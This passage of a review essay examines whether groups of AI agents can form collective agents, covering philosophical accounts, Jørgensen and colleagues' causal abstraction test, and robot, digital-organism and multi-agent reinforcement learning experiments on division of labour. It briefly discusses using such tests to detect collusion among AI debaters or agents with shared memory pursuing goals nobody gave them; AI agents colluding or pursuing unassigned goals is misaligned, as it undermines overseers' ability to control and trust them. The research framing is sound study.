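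Some AI agents could come close to meeting Bratman's conditions. One instance may plan to test a repair once another has finished it, while the other plans to leave notes for the tester. Gilbert's account is harder to apply. An instance can easily write "we agreed to do this" because people often write such things, so the sentence is poor evidence that the instance is committed. It would be stronger evidence if instances regularly asked the others before abandoning a shared task, and objected when another dropped one without asking.

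Dennett ascribes goals to a system wherever doing so helps to predict its behaviour, which he calls taking the "intentional stance". Applying this rule to a group requires no evidence about what its members have in mind. List treats such successful prediction as good evidence of agency, but thinks that to be an agent is to actually have the states and capacities in the three conditions.

The two views can give different answers about the thousand copies that sell the same shares on the same bad news. The copies do fairly well on Dennett's test, but List's conditions also call for beliefs and goals that belong to the group, perhaps in a shared record or an agreed plan, and this group has none. The behavioural definition that Jørgensen and colleagues state mathematically is closer to Dennett's view.

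The argument over group agents continues. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks "Do Groups Really Exist?" and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's experimental work on how human cooperation evolved.

### The objection that groups only act "as if"

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez denies that groups literally intend anything. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he argues that individual members are always causally responsible for what a corporation does, and that people can attribute only "as if" intentions to the corporation. As Fourie explains, Velasquez holds that a person's intentions are intrinsic because they reside in a conscious mind. A corporation has no such mind, so people who say it intends something are either drawing an analogy with human beings or, as lawyers often do, declaring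 that everyone should treat it as if it had intentions.

In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that even if corporations have intentions, a corporation isn't to blame for an act merely because it intended the act and one of its members carried it out. The intention must also cause the act in the right way. They imagine a mafia boss who plans to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, the toddler in his arms picks up a real gun, takes it for a toy and shoots the rival dead. The boss intended the rival's death and someone close to him caused it, but he didn't murder him, because his intention didn't bring about the shooting.

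Their concern is moral blame, but the point is also useful for studying AI groups. Suppose a thousand instances share a record that states a goal, and all of them work towards it. They might have done the same work without reading the record, so their work alone doesn't show that the group is pursuing its goal. An experimenter could test this by changing the stated goal and seeing whether the instances' behaviour changes.

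List agrees that a group can act only if some of its members act, but denies that the group's actions are therefore the members' actions. The company that gives up its pay rise is a good test, because it isn't obvious whose intention the company is carrying out when every employee opposes the decision. A sceptic can reply that each employee chose to follow the procedure. Bhargava and Velasquez make a similar point about orders within a corporation, which come from the members' contributions even if no member would have preferred them. The two sides may agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether describing only the employees leaves anything out, and the answer may differ from one group to another.

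The "as if" objection is weaker against groups of AI agents than against companies. Velasquez contrasts a company, which has no conscious mind, with its employees, who have conscious minds. If a single language model agent isn't conscious, then by Velasquez's criterion it also has only "as if" intentions. In that case, the objection gives no reason to consider a group of such agents less of an agent than its members.

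Bhargava and Velasquez also warn against using corporations as a model for an AI agent's responsibility. They argue that a corporation consists of agents and acts through them, while an AI agent does neither. This is a fair point about a single AI agent, but a group of AI agents does consist of agents and act through them, so it is closer to a corporation. List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with people and institutions in place of electronic hardware.

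### From specialisation to group agency

Division of labour alone satisfies none of these accounts. A mine, a steelworks and a car maker divide the work of producing a car, but each may be seeking its own profit and know little about the others' plans. They need no shared intention or joint commitment, and they have no common set of beliefs and goals. An observer also learns little by treating them as one agent, since their separate pursuit of profit already explains what they do. The same is true of ten AI instances that take different jobs from a shared list. Conversely, the three agents that voted on the repair could form a view as a group even though they all did the same kind of work.

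Genewein and colleagues nevertheless argue that if AI becomes more efficient when it specialises, the pressure to specialise will force AI agents to coordinate and cooperate, and group agency "may easily emerge" from that. They imagine fully automated corporations with beliefs and goals distinct from those of the agents inside them.

The argument depends on specialisation benefiting the group, but Genewein and colleagues themselves judge that AI groups now often gain more from working in parallel. The step from cooperation to agency is also doubtful. Specialists have to coordinate, but they can often do so through prices or a list of jobs, as the mine and the steelworks do. List's striking workers also coordinate without becoming a group agent.

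The argument for treating a group as an agent is stronger when specialists have to act on a single decision. Suppose one AI agent only investigates whether a repair fixes the fault, another only checks whether it breaks anything else, and a program releases any repair that both approve. The group then acts on the judgment that the repair fixes the fault and breaks nothing else, although neither agent has considered that combined judgment. Division of labour has produced a judgment that belongs to the group and to no member, but it is only one judgment, made according to a fixed rule. We would have more reason to call the group an agent if it kept its decisions consistent as new evidence arrived, and changed its members' tasks when the old arrangement no longer served its goal.

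### Agency without consciousness

Meeting all of List's conditions would not be enough to make a group conscious. The conditions concern what an agent's states do, such as representing the world and guiding action. They leave open whether the agent has phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in those states. A company can represent its debts in its accounts and act to reduce them without feeling worried, even if its employees do.

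List also distinguishes intentional agency from moral agency, which is more demanding. A chess program might pursue a goal without being able to consider whether it ought to. List thinks AI systems could in principle become responsible moral agents, as corporations can. He also thinks consciousness might give them a stronger moral status, but he regards conscious AI as very hypothetical.

On Velasquez's view, only something conscious can have intrinsic intentions. Someone who holds this view should say only that a well-organised group behaves as if it had goals, and should not infer from List's conditions that the group must be conscious. The as-if description may be enough for a safety researcher to predict whether the group will continue a task after losing some of its members.

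## A causal test of whether a group can be modelled as one agent

Ascribing a goal to a group tests for collective agency only if the resulting predictions could be wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues (Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning, April 2026) turn Dennett's idea into such a test. They compare a detailed model of the group, which includes every member and each member's goal, with a simpler model that replaces the members with a single agent that has one goal. The group is a collective agent if the simpler model still gives the right answers after someone intervenes, for example by changing what the members want or how their actions affect the world.

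### Causal games and mechanisms

The detailed model is a causal game. It specifies what each agent decides, what each agent is trying to increase (its utility), which chance events matter, and which of these depend on which. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a single agent. A mouse chooses to run left or right, may slip and end up on the other side, and may find cheese where it ends up. Suppose it reaches the side it chose 90% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 80% of the time. Running right gives it a 74% chance of the cheese (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and running left gives it 26%.

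Where the mouse runs and whether it finds cheese are ordinary variables. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which specifies how its value comes about. The chance of slipping is a mechanism variable, and so is the mouse's policy, its rule for choosing a side. If someone makes the floor so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose 80% of the time, running right gives it only a 32% chance of the cheese, and running left gives it 68%. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the floor will start running left, while a clockwork mouse will keep running right.

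Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a utility and a notion of rationality, and the notion they mainly use is best response. Let c be the context, meaning the settings of all the other mechanisms. A policy s is a best response if no other available policy s′ has a higher expected utility U in that context:

E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c] for every s′

The mouse is an agent in this sense if its policy is a best response in every context, including contexts that only an experimenter would create. In a game with several agents, each agent's policy is part of the context for the others. The game's solutions are then its Nash equilibria, and there can be more than one. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

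### Goals that explain nothing

Under this definition, anything counts as an agent with a constant utility. If every outcome is worth 5, all policies are equally good, so whatever a rock does is a best response. This description is never wrong because it makes no predictions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples. An observer can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

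Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent, which must respond to its context. There must be two contexts, c and c′, in which it behaves differently even when its immediate inputs are the same. If S is its action and PA stands for those inputs, the condition is

P(S | PA) in context c ≠ P(S | PA) in context c′

The live mouse passes, and the clockwork mouse and the broken thermostat fail. The condition excludes unresponsive systems, but it doesn't rule out constant utilities. Something that changed its behaviour haphazardly whenever its circumstances changed would still pass with a constant utility, because a constant utility makes every policy a best response. Anyone who uses the test also has to name a goal specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong.

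### When one agent can stand in for many

Scientists often replace a detailed model with a simpler one. Physicists use a gas's temperature and pressure to predict how it will respond to heating, without tracking the roughly 10²² molecules in each litre. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, worked out when such a replacement is legitimate and described a case where it failed. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which is bad for the heart, with HDL, which is good for it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so a model that contains only total cholesterol can't predict how a diet will affect the heart.

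Jørgensen and colleagues apply this reasoning to agents. They use one translation, τ, to turn detailed outcomes into simple ones, and another, ω, to turn an intervention on the members into an intervention on the simpler model. If V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones, the simpler model is a valid abstraction when, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

distribution of τ(V) after y = distribution of V* after ω(y)

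In other words, intervening on the members and then summarising the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention into the simpler model and running that model. The two models must also agree when nobody intervenes. In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the simpler model corresponds to something an experimenter could do to the members. A supposed group goal fails in the same way as total cholesterol if two interventions count as the same change to that goal but make the group act differently.

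Agents that share a goal can still fail the test. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, receives 1 if both choose 0, and receives nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can also settle on 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model has two solutions and the single-agent model has one, so under best response the pair is not a collective agent. Giving every AI instance the same objective therefore does not necessarily create a collective agent.

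The same pair does pass under what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, in which each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Both then choose 1. (If two combinations were equally good, the agents would also need some way to settle on the same one.)

### An actor and a critic

In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a program called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. Suppose such a system chooses between a main road and a back road and is rewarded for arriving on time. It has a 90% chance of arriving on time if the road it takes is clear and a 10% chance if that road is jammed. The main road is clear 70% of the time and the back road 50%. An accurate critic puts the chance of arriving on time at 66% for the main road and 50% for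 the back road, so the actor takes the main road.

Neither program's objective is to arrive on time. The actor's utility is Q(A), the critic's estimate for action A, so it chooses the action with the highest estimate even when the estimate is wrong. The critic's utility is −(R − Q(A))², where R is the actual reward, so it is highest when the estimate is accurate. A correctly predicted late arrival therefore scores as well for the critic as a correctly predicted punctual one.

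Now suppose roadworks leave the main road clear only 20% of the time. The critic lowers its estimate for that road to 26%, and the actor switches to the back road. If an experimenter freezes the critic's estimates before the roadworks begin, the actor keeps taking the main road.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model containing only the action, the state of the road and the reward is a strong abstraction of this kind of system, and that the model's single agent maximises the reward. The proof works mostly by substitution. The critic's best estimates equal the expected rewards, so an actor that picks the action with the highest estimate also picks the one with the highest expected reward, whatever the probabilities are.

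This resolved a puzzle about how to analyse an AI system's incentives. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the diagrams researchers used for this. One apparently reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system shows the critic as the only agent, which wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues showed that their method for finding agents identifies two agents in this system, and suggested that a coarser diagram with one agent was also accurate. They gave no formal argument for the coarser diagram, but the abstraction proof now provides one.

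The actor-critic system is a simple example of a group with a goal that none of its members has. A safety researcher who examined the actor and the critic separately would not find either one pursuing reward. But engineers build these systems to obtain reward, so the goal is not emergent. The proof also covers only interventions that the simpler model can represent. That model has no critic, so it cannot represent freezing the critic's estimates. The pair acts as one agent as long as the critic can keep responding to the world.

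### When the members never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition 16, that rules out collective agency in some groups. It applies when the simpler model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one and two further assumptions hold:

- The members whose actions make up the group's decision have independent mechanisms, which means that their policies stay the same however the other mechanisms change.
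- The translation preserves every distinction among the inputs to the group's decision. (In mathematical terms, τ is injective on those inputs.)

The group's decision is then not a non-trivial agent, because a non-trivial agent would have to respond differently to the same inputs in at least one pair of contexts. Because the abstraction is strong, an experimenter can produce any two contexts in the simpler model by intervening on the detailed model. The members' policies are the same in both contexts, so the members respond to the same inputs in the same way. The translation loses nothing about those inputs, so the group also responds to them in the same way in both contexts.

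The assumption about inputs is necessary because a careless summary can make fixed behaviour look adaptive. Suppose a group of programs always adds servers when queue A is long and always deletes old jobs when queue B is long. If the simpler model includes only whether "a queue is long", then changing which queue tends to fill up will make the group seem to have changed its policy, even though no program has changed. This assumption limits what the result can tell us about ant colonies. In the fixed-threshold model, every worker follows a rule that never changes. But a description of the whole colony usually leaves out details such as which larvae are hungry, so the proposition doesn't settle whether the colony is an agent.

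Whether the proposition applies to language model agents depends on what the modeller counts as a mechanism. If the mechanism is an instance's fixed weights and everything the instance reads is input, the mechanism never responds to context, and the proposition rules out a non-trivial group agent wherever the other assumptions hold. If the mechanism is the instance's current plan, news of a rule change can alter it, and the proposition no longer applies. Abel and colleagues make the general point that observers can call the same policy adaptive because its outputs vary with its inputs, or fixed because the same input always produces the same output.

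MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise Kenton's method for a related reason. The method does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism, so it can identify an agent in one version of a model and none in another version that is essentially the same. Jørgensen and colleagues also rely on mechanism variables, so their test has some of the same problem.

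### Five countries and three ways to vote

Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether countries behave like single agents in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. The countries had between 99 and 412 citizens each. If q is the pollution of a citizen's own country and Q is the world total, the citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

Each citizen thus benefits from some pollution at home, with diminishing returns, and loses from pollution worldwide. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The interventions lower a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

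In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form. A neural network learns to translate the changes in 1,000 citizens' preferences into one change for each country. The simpler model then predicts how much each country will pollute when the countries respond to one another. This method builds on *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023), which constructs models that need less compute than the simulations they replace and still predict the effects of a policy approximately correctly.

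Jørgensen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the pre-intervention pollution levels. The table gives the average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
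| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, and payments make it in their interest to be honest. The country then adopts the pollution level that maximises its citizens' total utility. The sum of utilities of the form above has the same form, so each country is exactly an agent of the kind in the simpler model. The remaining error comes from estimating the model, not from disunity in the country.

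Under median voting, the country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred pollution levels. This rule has no such exact result, but the simpler model still predicts the outcome well. Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, whose preferences determine that country's pollution. The model has to predict the outcome without information about who will win.

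The citizens are the same under all three rules, so the difference in unity comes from the decision procedure and not from how much the members agree. The random dictator rule fails because the lottery breaks the stable link between what the members want and what the country does. Concentrated power isn't the cause, because if the same citizen always ruled, the country would fit the simpler model exactly, with that citizen's utility as its own. Similarly, a group with an orchestrator can be as coherent as the orchestrator. For AI groups, this suggests looking at how the instances settle disagreements and whether they do so the same way each time.

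The random dictator result is less clear than the others. Much of the error comes from the lottery, which also makes the baseline nearly four times as inaccurate as it is under the other rules. A model that predicted the average over many lotteries might show more regularity. Jørgensen and colleagues also had to estimate part of this model differently, because the random choice of dictators would have biased their usual method.

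### What the scores measure

The simulation makes collective agency a matter of degree, which suits groups that are partly unified. But 95.0% and 88.6% are reductions in prediction error, not measures of how much of an agent a country is. They depend on the interventions, which here lowered a by at most 0.1 from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65, and on a weak baseline that ignores every intervention. Beating that baseline shows that the simpler model captures some of the interventions' effects. To show that its accuracy comes from treating countries as agents, it should also beat a neural network that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without giving the countries goals. Jørgensen and colleagues do not report that comparison.

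A very flexible translation may also make the simpler model fit whatever the group is like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if there are no limits on the translation between them. In one experiment, they perfectly matched untrained language models to an algorithm for a language task. Their result concerns the inside of neural networks, not groups of agents, but Jørgensen and colleagues also place few limits on ω in their general definition and think that any further limits should depend on the application. Testing on new interventions, as Jørgensen and colleagues did in the voting simulation, gives some protection, and so would choosing the translation before seeing the results.

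The test is a step towards a theory that the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit had called for in *Hierarchical Agency*. Kulveit wanted mathematics in which a group and its members are the same type of object, so that agents can consist of agents at any number of levels. Jørgensen's models meet that condition. Kulveit also wanted to describe conflict between levels, such as a corporation trying to make its employees more loyal, or a group gaining agency at its members' expense. Such conflict is harder to describe with Jørgensen's approach, because the simpler model replaces the members and so cannot show the group acting on them.

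### Applying the test to language model agents

Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language model agents only in an appendix, as a possible application, and report no experiments with them. They suggest using the test to check for collusion in AI debates, or to see whether agents with a shared memory are pursuing a goal nobody gave them. Later work on groups of language models, such as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), instead measures what information the agents carry jointly.

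Applying the causal test to such a group would be difficult. Jørgensen's models describe the policies that agents settle on, not how they reach them, but agents that learn at the same time can keep cycling through policies without settling. A language model agent also has far too many possible policies to list. For large systems, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating each agent's whole policy as a single move in a smaller game. Best response may also be the wrong notion of rationality, but the definition allows others, such as choosing a policy that is only approximately best.

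AI groups are easier to test than countries or companies because an experimenter can restart many copies of the same group from the same saved state. The experimenter could change some instances' instructions in one copy, change how difficult an action is in another, and leave a third unchanged. The group would pass if a single goal, chosen in advance, predicted its responses to changes that were not used to choose that goal. Even a complete record of what a group did on one occasion can't provide this evidence, because many goals may fit the same behaviour until someone intervenes.

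## Experiments with robots, digital organisms and trained agents

Robots, self-copying programs and trained neural networks have divided work without anyone assigning each member a task. In every case, though, the designers supplied part of the result, such as a list of possible jobs, a rule for switching between them or a reward for the whole team.

### Identical robots that form teams

In *Division of Labour in Self-organised Groups*, Groß, Nouyan and colleagues (2008) gave up to 12 identical robots the job of dragging an object, called the prey, to a nest. The robots were 19 cm tall, each had a gripper, and they started at random places in an arena of 5 by 3 metres. Moving the prey took at least two robots, and no robot could see far enough to find its way between the prey and the nest.

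The robots got around this by forming chains that started at the nest. A robot that reached the end of a chain joined it with a fixed probability, and the last robot in a chain left with another fixed probability, so chains kept growing and dissolving in different directions. When a robot in a chain saw the prey, it stayed in place, and the chain became a path. Other robots followed the path, gripped the prey or a robot already holding it, and pulled. As the prey reached each robot in the chain, that robot left and drove back to the nest. At the longest distance, 240 cm, the task needed at least eight robots in the chain and two pulling. Groß and colleagues ran one trial per combination of group size and distance. The group was large enough in 33 of these combinations, and it brought the prey to the nest in 27 of them.

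Every robot ran the same hand-written program, which contained seven behaviours and the conditions for switching between them. The roles were therefore not emergent, but the program did not specify which robot would take which role. In one trial, five robots formed the path while two pulled. As the path dissolved, the robots that left it rested at the nest before setting out again, and two of them joined the pulling.

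The robots in *Teamwork in Self-Organized Robot Colonies* (Nouyan, Groß and colleagues, 2009) divided labour without specialising. In 75% of cases, a robot took on four or five of the seven roles during a trial, and the median number of role changes was 14.5. The paper calls the result a "dynamical hierarchy of teamwork" because small teams worked together as parts of larger ones. No robot commanded the others, and the nearest thing to an order was a sound that a robot made when it left the chain of robots, which made the pullers pause while it got out of the way.

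In other robot experiments, researchers either built in differences between the robots or let differences develop. In *The call of duty*, each robot went out for food when the nest's energy fell below that robot's own threshold. In *Division of Labour in a Group of Robots*, Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg let each robot adjust a parameter as it gained experience. The robots came to divide the work, and those best at retrieving objects were more likely to become active retrievers.

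### Evolving a division of work

Some leafcutter ants climb a tree and drop pieces of leaf, while others collect the pieces from the pile below. *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* (Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues, 2015) recreated this in a simulation where four robots had to bring objects down a slope to a nest. The robots climbed at a tenth of their speed on level ground, but a dropped object slid down much faster than a robot could carry it.

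Ferrante and colleagues first wrote three strategies by hand and tried every mix of them. On the slope, the best team was two droppers and two collectors, which brought home 144 objects in 5,000 seconds. On flat ground, it was four generalists, which brought home 120.

They then removed the ready-made strategies. The robots could drive towards a light or away from it, wander, pick up an object and drop it, and they could sense which area they were in and whether they were carrying anything. An evolutionary algorithm combined these abilities into programs made of rules, favouring the programs whose teams brought home the most objects. All four robots in a team ran the same program. After 2,000 generations, 13 of the 22 runs had produced teams in which most objects were handled by more than one robot. None did so on flat ground. The best evolved program averaged 135 objects, not significantly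 different from the hand-designed team's 144.

In a typical trial of one evolved program, all four robots first drove up the slope. Within 500 to 1,000 seconds, two were dropping objects and two were collecting them. A robot on its way up took any object it found at the bottom and kept climbing if it found none, so the size of the pile influenced how many robots stayed below. Through this stigmergy, the roles could shift whenever the pile grew or shrank. Three of the eight best programs used a memory variable that could in principle have evolved into something like a response threshold, but none did.

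The slope favoured dividing the work partly because it made changing jobs slow. *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (Goldsby, 2011) directly varied the time lost in changing jobs. The experiments used Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Groups of genetically identical programs gathered resources by performing nine logic operations, each tied to its own limited resource, and a group reproduced once it had gathered enough. A program lost 0, 25 or 50 processing cycles, depending on the experiment, each time it switched operations.

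Goldsby measured division of labour by how much knowing which program is acting helps predict the operation it performs. The score is zero if every program does the same mix of operations. The table gives the average scores from 50 trials at each setting.

| Cost of switching | Group needs 250 units | Group needs 500 units | Group needs 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
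| 25 cycles | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 50 cycles | 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.91 |

Groups that needed 500 units performed five or six kinds of operation whatever the penalty for switching, so their higher scores came from programs doing narrower jobs. With a requirement of 1,000 units, groups divided labour even when switching carried no penalty, so the penalty mattered much less. The initial supplies were too small for these groups, so they had to draw on all the resources at once as they flowed in. Goldsby takes this as evidence that working in parallel can also favour division of labour.

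A group can also split its effort well without specialists. In simulations reported in *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor*, colonies did best when workers divided their effort between two tasks in a ratio of three to one. When switching tasks carried no penalty, colonies of workers with evolved neural networks reached that ratio. In 19 of 20 simulations, the workers in every colony switched tasks more often than expected by chance, rather than specialising.

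In an environment with 25 possible roles, one of Goldsby's groups evolved a rule based on position that kept its identical programs from all choosing the same role. Each program multiplied its row number by five and added its column number, so the program in row 2 and column 3 took role 13. The group performed 24 of the roles this way. When Goldsby disabled location sensing in the best groups from this environment, their median score fell from 2.39 to 0. In the environment with logic operations, disabling messages had the same effect, while disabling location sensing made little difference.

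Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) found in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality* that when the penalty for switching tasks was high, some colony members in many cases became unable to work alone. In a post for the BEACON Center, an evolution research centre, Goldsby describes a colony that performed seven kinds of task, although its members could perform only one when placed alone. In the colony, they passed results to neighbours, which used them to perform more complex tasks. But when the penalty was low, single programs evolved to do many kinds of task, so the colony's abilities partly resulted from its members' dependence on one another.

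### Training agents to take different roles

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights after each batch of attempts, instead of keeping whichever programs work, as evolution does. Many multi-agent methods train a single network for all the agents, which speeds up learning but can make it hard for them to learn different skills. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) presents a method meant to let agents share what they learn and still behave differently. Each agent computes a role, represented by three numbers, from what it currently observes. The role then sets the weights of the network that chooses the agent's actions.

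Wang and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. One favours roles that match an agent's behaviour over time, so that roles don't change at every moment. The other pushes each pair of agents either to have similar roles or to behave differently. They tested the method on battles in the video game StarCraft II, where every agent received the same reward. In a battle between ten Marines and eleven enemy Marines, the healthiest Marines moved forward to draw fire while the others shot from further back. On a harder map, a team with three types of unit learned to win as its roles separated, but it never won without the two added terms. Nobody told any particular unit what to do, but the training objective explicitly encouraged the units to differ.

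In later work, *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) studied when trained agents should specialise, using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They estimated how much time a second cook would save if both cooks were generalists, meaning that each did every step. If half the work happens at a pot that only one cook can use at a time, a second generalist speeds up only the other half, and the total time falls by a quarter. With two pots, it would fall by half. The case for specialising is stronger when a second generalist saves less time.

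Mieczkowski and colleagues found a moderate correlation in the expected direction. But as the number of possible situations in the game grew, agents tended to specialise even where generalists would in theory have been more efficient. The researchers suggest that the training algorithms may be biased towards specialists. Roles in a trained team may therefore reflect how the agents learned rather than what the task required.

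### Cleaners and eaters

In the game Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples grow back only while the dirt stays below a threshold. Agents earn a reward for eating apples but nothing for cleaning. The team needs both jobs done, but the river and the orchard are in different places, so an agent that does both loses time walking between them. A team can therefore do well by keeping some agents in each place.

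An agent rewarded only for the apples it eats would prefer to leave the cleaning to others. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, removed this incentive by training every agent on the team's total reward, so a cleaner benefits as much from an apple as the agent that eats it.

Mao and Perrault used language models with roughly two to four billion parameters. When one untrained model had to choose each movement itself, it fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of its decisions and never turned to face the dirt first. They therefore gave the agents a menu of actions such as "eat apple" and "clean dirt", and a separate program worked out the necessary moves. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, drafted the menu from the game's source code, and an automatic procedure hid options that could not work at that moment. Each agent also had its own adapter, a small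 set of trainable weights added to a shared model whose own weights stayed fixed.

The training compared the team's results across several episodes. Suppose four episodes yield 60, 80, 100 and 120 apples. The training then makes all seven agents' choices in the 120-apple episode more likely and their choices in the 60-apple episode less likely, whatever each agent contributed. This rewards a useful cleaner, but also an agent that was idle while the others did well.

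Before training, the teams collected no apples. Afterwards, they averaged between 60 and 106 per episode, depending on which of four language models was used. Mao and Perrault examined the roles in one training run. Three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three ate none and stayed by the river, and one hardly moved. Mao and Perrault call the last agent a helper, but it isn't clear what it helped with. The three eaters' total of about 175 is nearly twice the team's average of 93 per episode for that model, so the counts probably cover more than one average episode.

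Nobody assigned the roles, but the menu already listed cleaning and eating as separate jobs, and the adapters allowed each agent to learn a different habit. Both the menu and the separate adapters affected the results. When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team averaged 0.1 apples. When the agents had separate adapters but wrote out their actions instead of picking from a menu, the team averaged 60, but all seven ate apples, and the agent that ate most changed from one episode to the next. Each of these comparisons rests on a single training run.

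The failure of the shared adapter is surprising, because Ferrante's robots and Goldsby's programs divided labour while running identical code. Mao and Perrault argue that cleaning and eating pull the shared weights in opposite directions, so training averages the two roles. Evolution doesn't average roles like this, because it tests each program as a whole. This may be why it could produce a single program that does different jobs in different circumstances.

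The two kinds of division of labour may also respond differently to losing members. If the collectors in Ferrante's simulation disappeared, the pile would grow, and other robots coming down the slope would have more to collect. A trained eater in Cleanup may keep eating as the river fills with dirt. Removing the three cleaners would show whether the others can take over, but Mao and Perrault don't report such a test.

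### High scores without cooperation

Mao and Perrault also trained pairs of agents to play Overcooked in two kitchens. In the first, each agent could reach everything needed to make soup. In the second, one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window, so the agents had to pass things across a counter. Mao and Perrault then tested each trained agent with its partner and alone.

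| Kitchen | Soups delivered by the pair | Soups delivered by each cook alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each side has everything | 6.8 | 4 and 2 |
| Each side lacks something | 7.6 | 0 and 0 |

The pairs' scores are similar, but only the second pair depended on cooperation. In the first kitchen, the cooks never passed anything to each other. One spent about 69% of its choices loading onions and did all the later steps, while the other waited in about 72% of its choices. Mao and Perrault describe this as one worker and one idler. That description may slightly understate the second cook's contribution, since the busier cook delivered at most four soups alone and the pair delivered 6.8. Even so, the pair's score seems to come more from two separate efforts than from teamwork.

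A score can also understate cooperation. In a third game, Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples from six patches, and a patch dies if they eat its last apple. Training raised the average harvest only modestly, from 77 apples to 98. But the untrained agents destroyed all six patches by about halfway through the game, while the trained agents kept about 2.5 alive to the end. Among the trained agents, roughly two harvested while the rest waited.

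Mao and Perrault cite a 2026 study by Biswas and colleagues, which found that agents in Overcooked can earn high rewards while hardly depending on each other. High reward is therefore not evidence of cooperation. To detect cooperation, an experimenter has to look at what the agents do, for instance by counting hand-offs or testing each agent alone.

### Whose goal the team pursues

These experiments show that identical or similar agents can come to divide labour, but they provide little evidence that a group can have a goal of its own. Ferrante's algorithm selected for the number of objects a team brought home, and Mao and Perrault rewarded every agent for the team's apples. Any such goal would come from the designers, as with the actor-critic system.

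A team with a shared reward can also get stuck in a worse outcome than a single agent would choose, like the pair of agents that can settle on 0 and 0. A single agent controlling all seven bodies in Cleanup could send some to the river and others to the orchard. The team with a shared adapter had the same reward but never settled into that division of labour. Some of Ferrante's runs also got stuck with each robot doing the whole job alone, although dividing the job would have brought back more objects.

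Even the members of a successful team may have learned only habits that earned reward during training. An experimenter could test this by changing Cleanup so that apples grow however dirty the river is. A cleaner that was trying to increase the team's harvest would eventually leave for the orchard, as long as it could observe the change, while one that had only learned to clean would stay at the river.

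Group goals are easier to study when the members' interests conflict with the group's. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that members of natural groups may gain most from one task while the group needs them to do another. Goldsby's dissertation includes an experiment on this kind of conflict, using groups of 25 programs. Programs gained a bonus for being leaders, but selection between groups favoured groups with one leader and 24 followers. Even when the bonus was large, the groups evolved to have few leaders and many followers.

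The groups thus acted against their members' individual incentives, but the goal of having one leader was not emergent either, because Goldsby had set it.

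## Measuring whether language model groups are more than their members

Evolved programs and trained agents divide labour partly because selection or reward favoured it. Developers usually group ready-made language models without any such pressure, so the members may not coordinate at all. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposed a way to tell a coordinated group from a set of agents running side by side. The method measures what can be predicted from the members' behaviour together but not from any one member's behaviour alone.

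### A game that identical agents lose

Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers must add up to a hidden target. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Psychologists had already used the game to study how people coordinate without talking.

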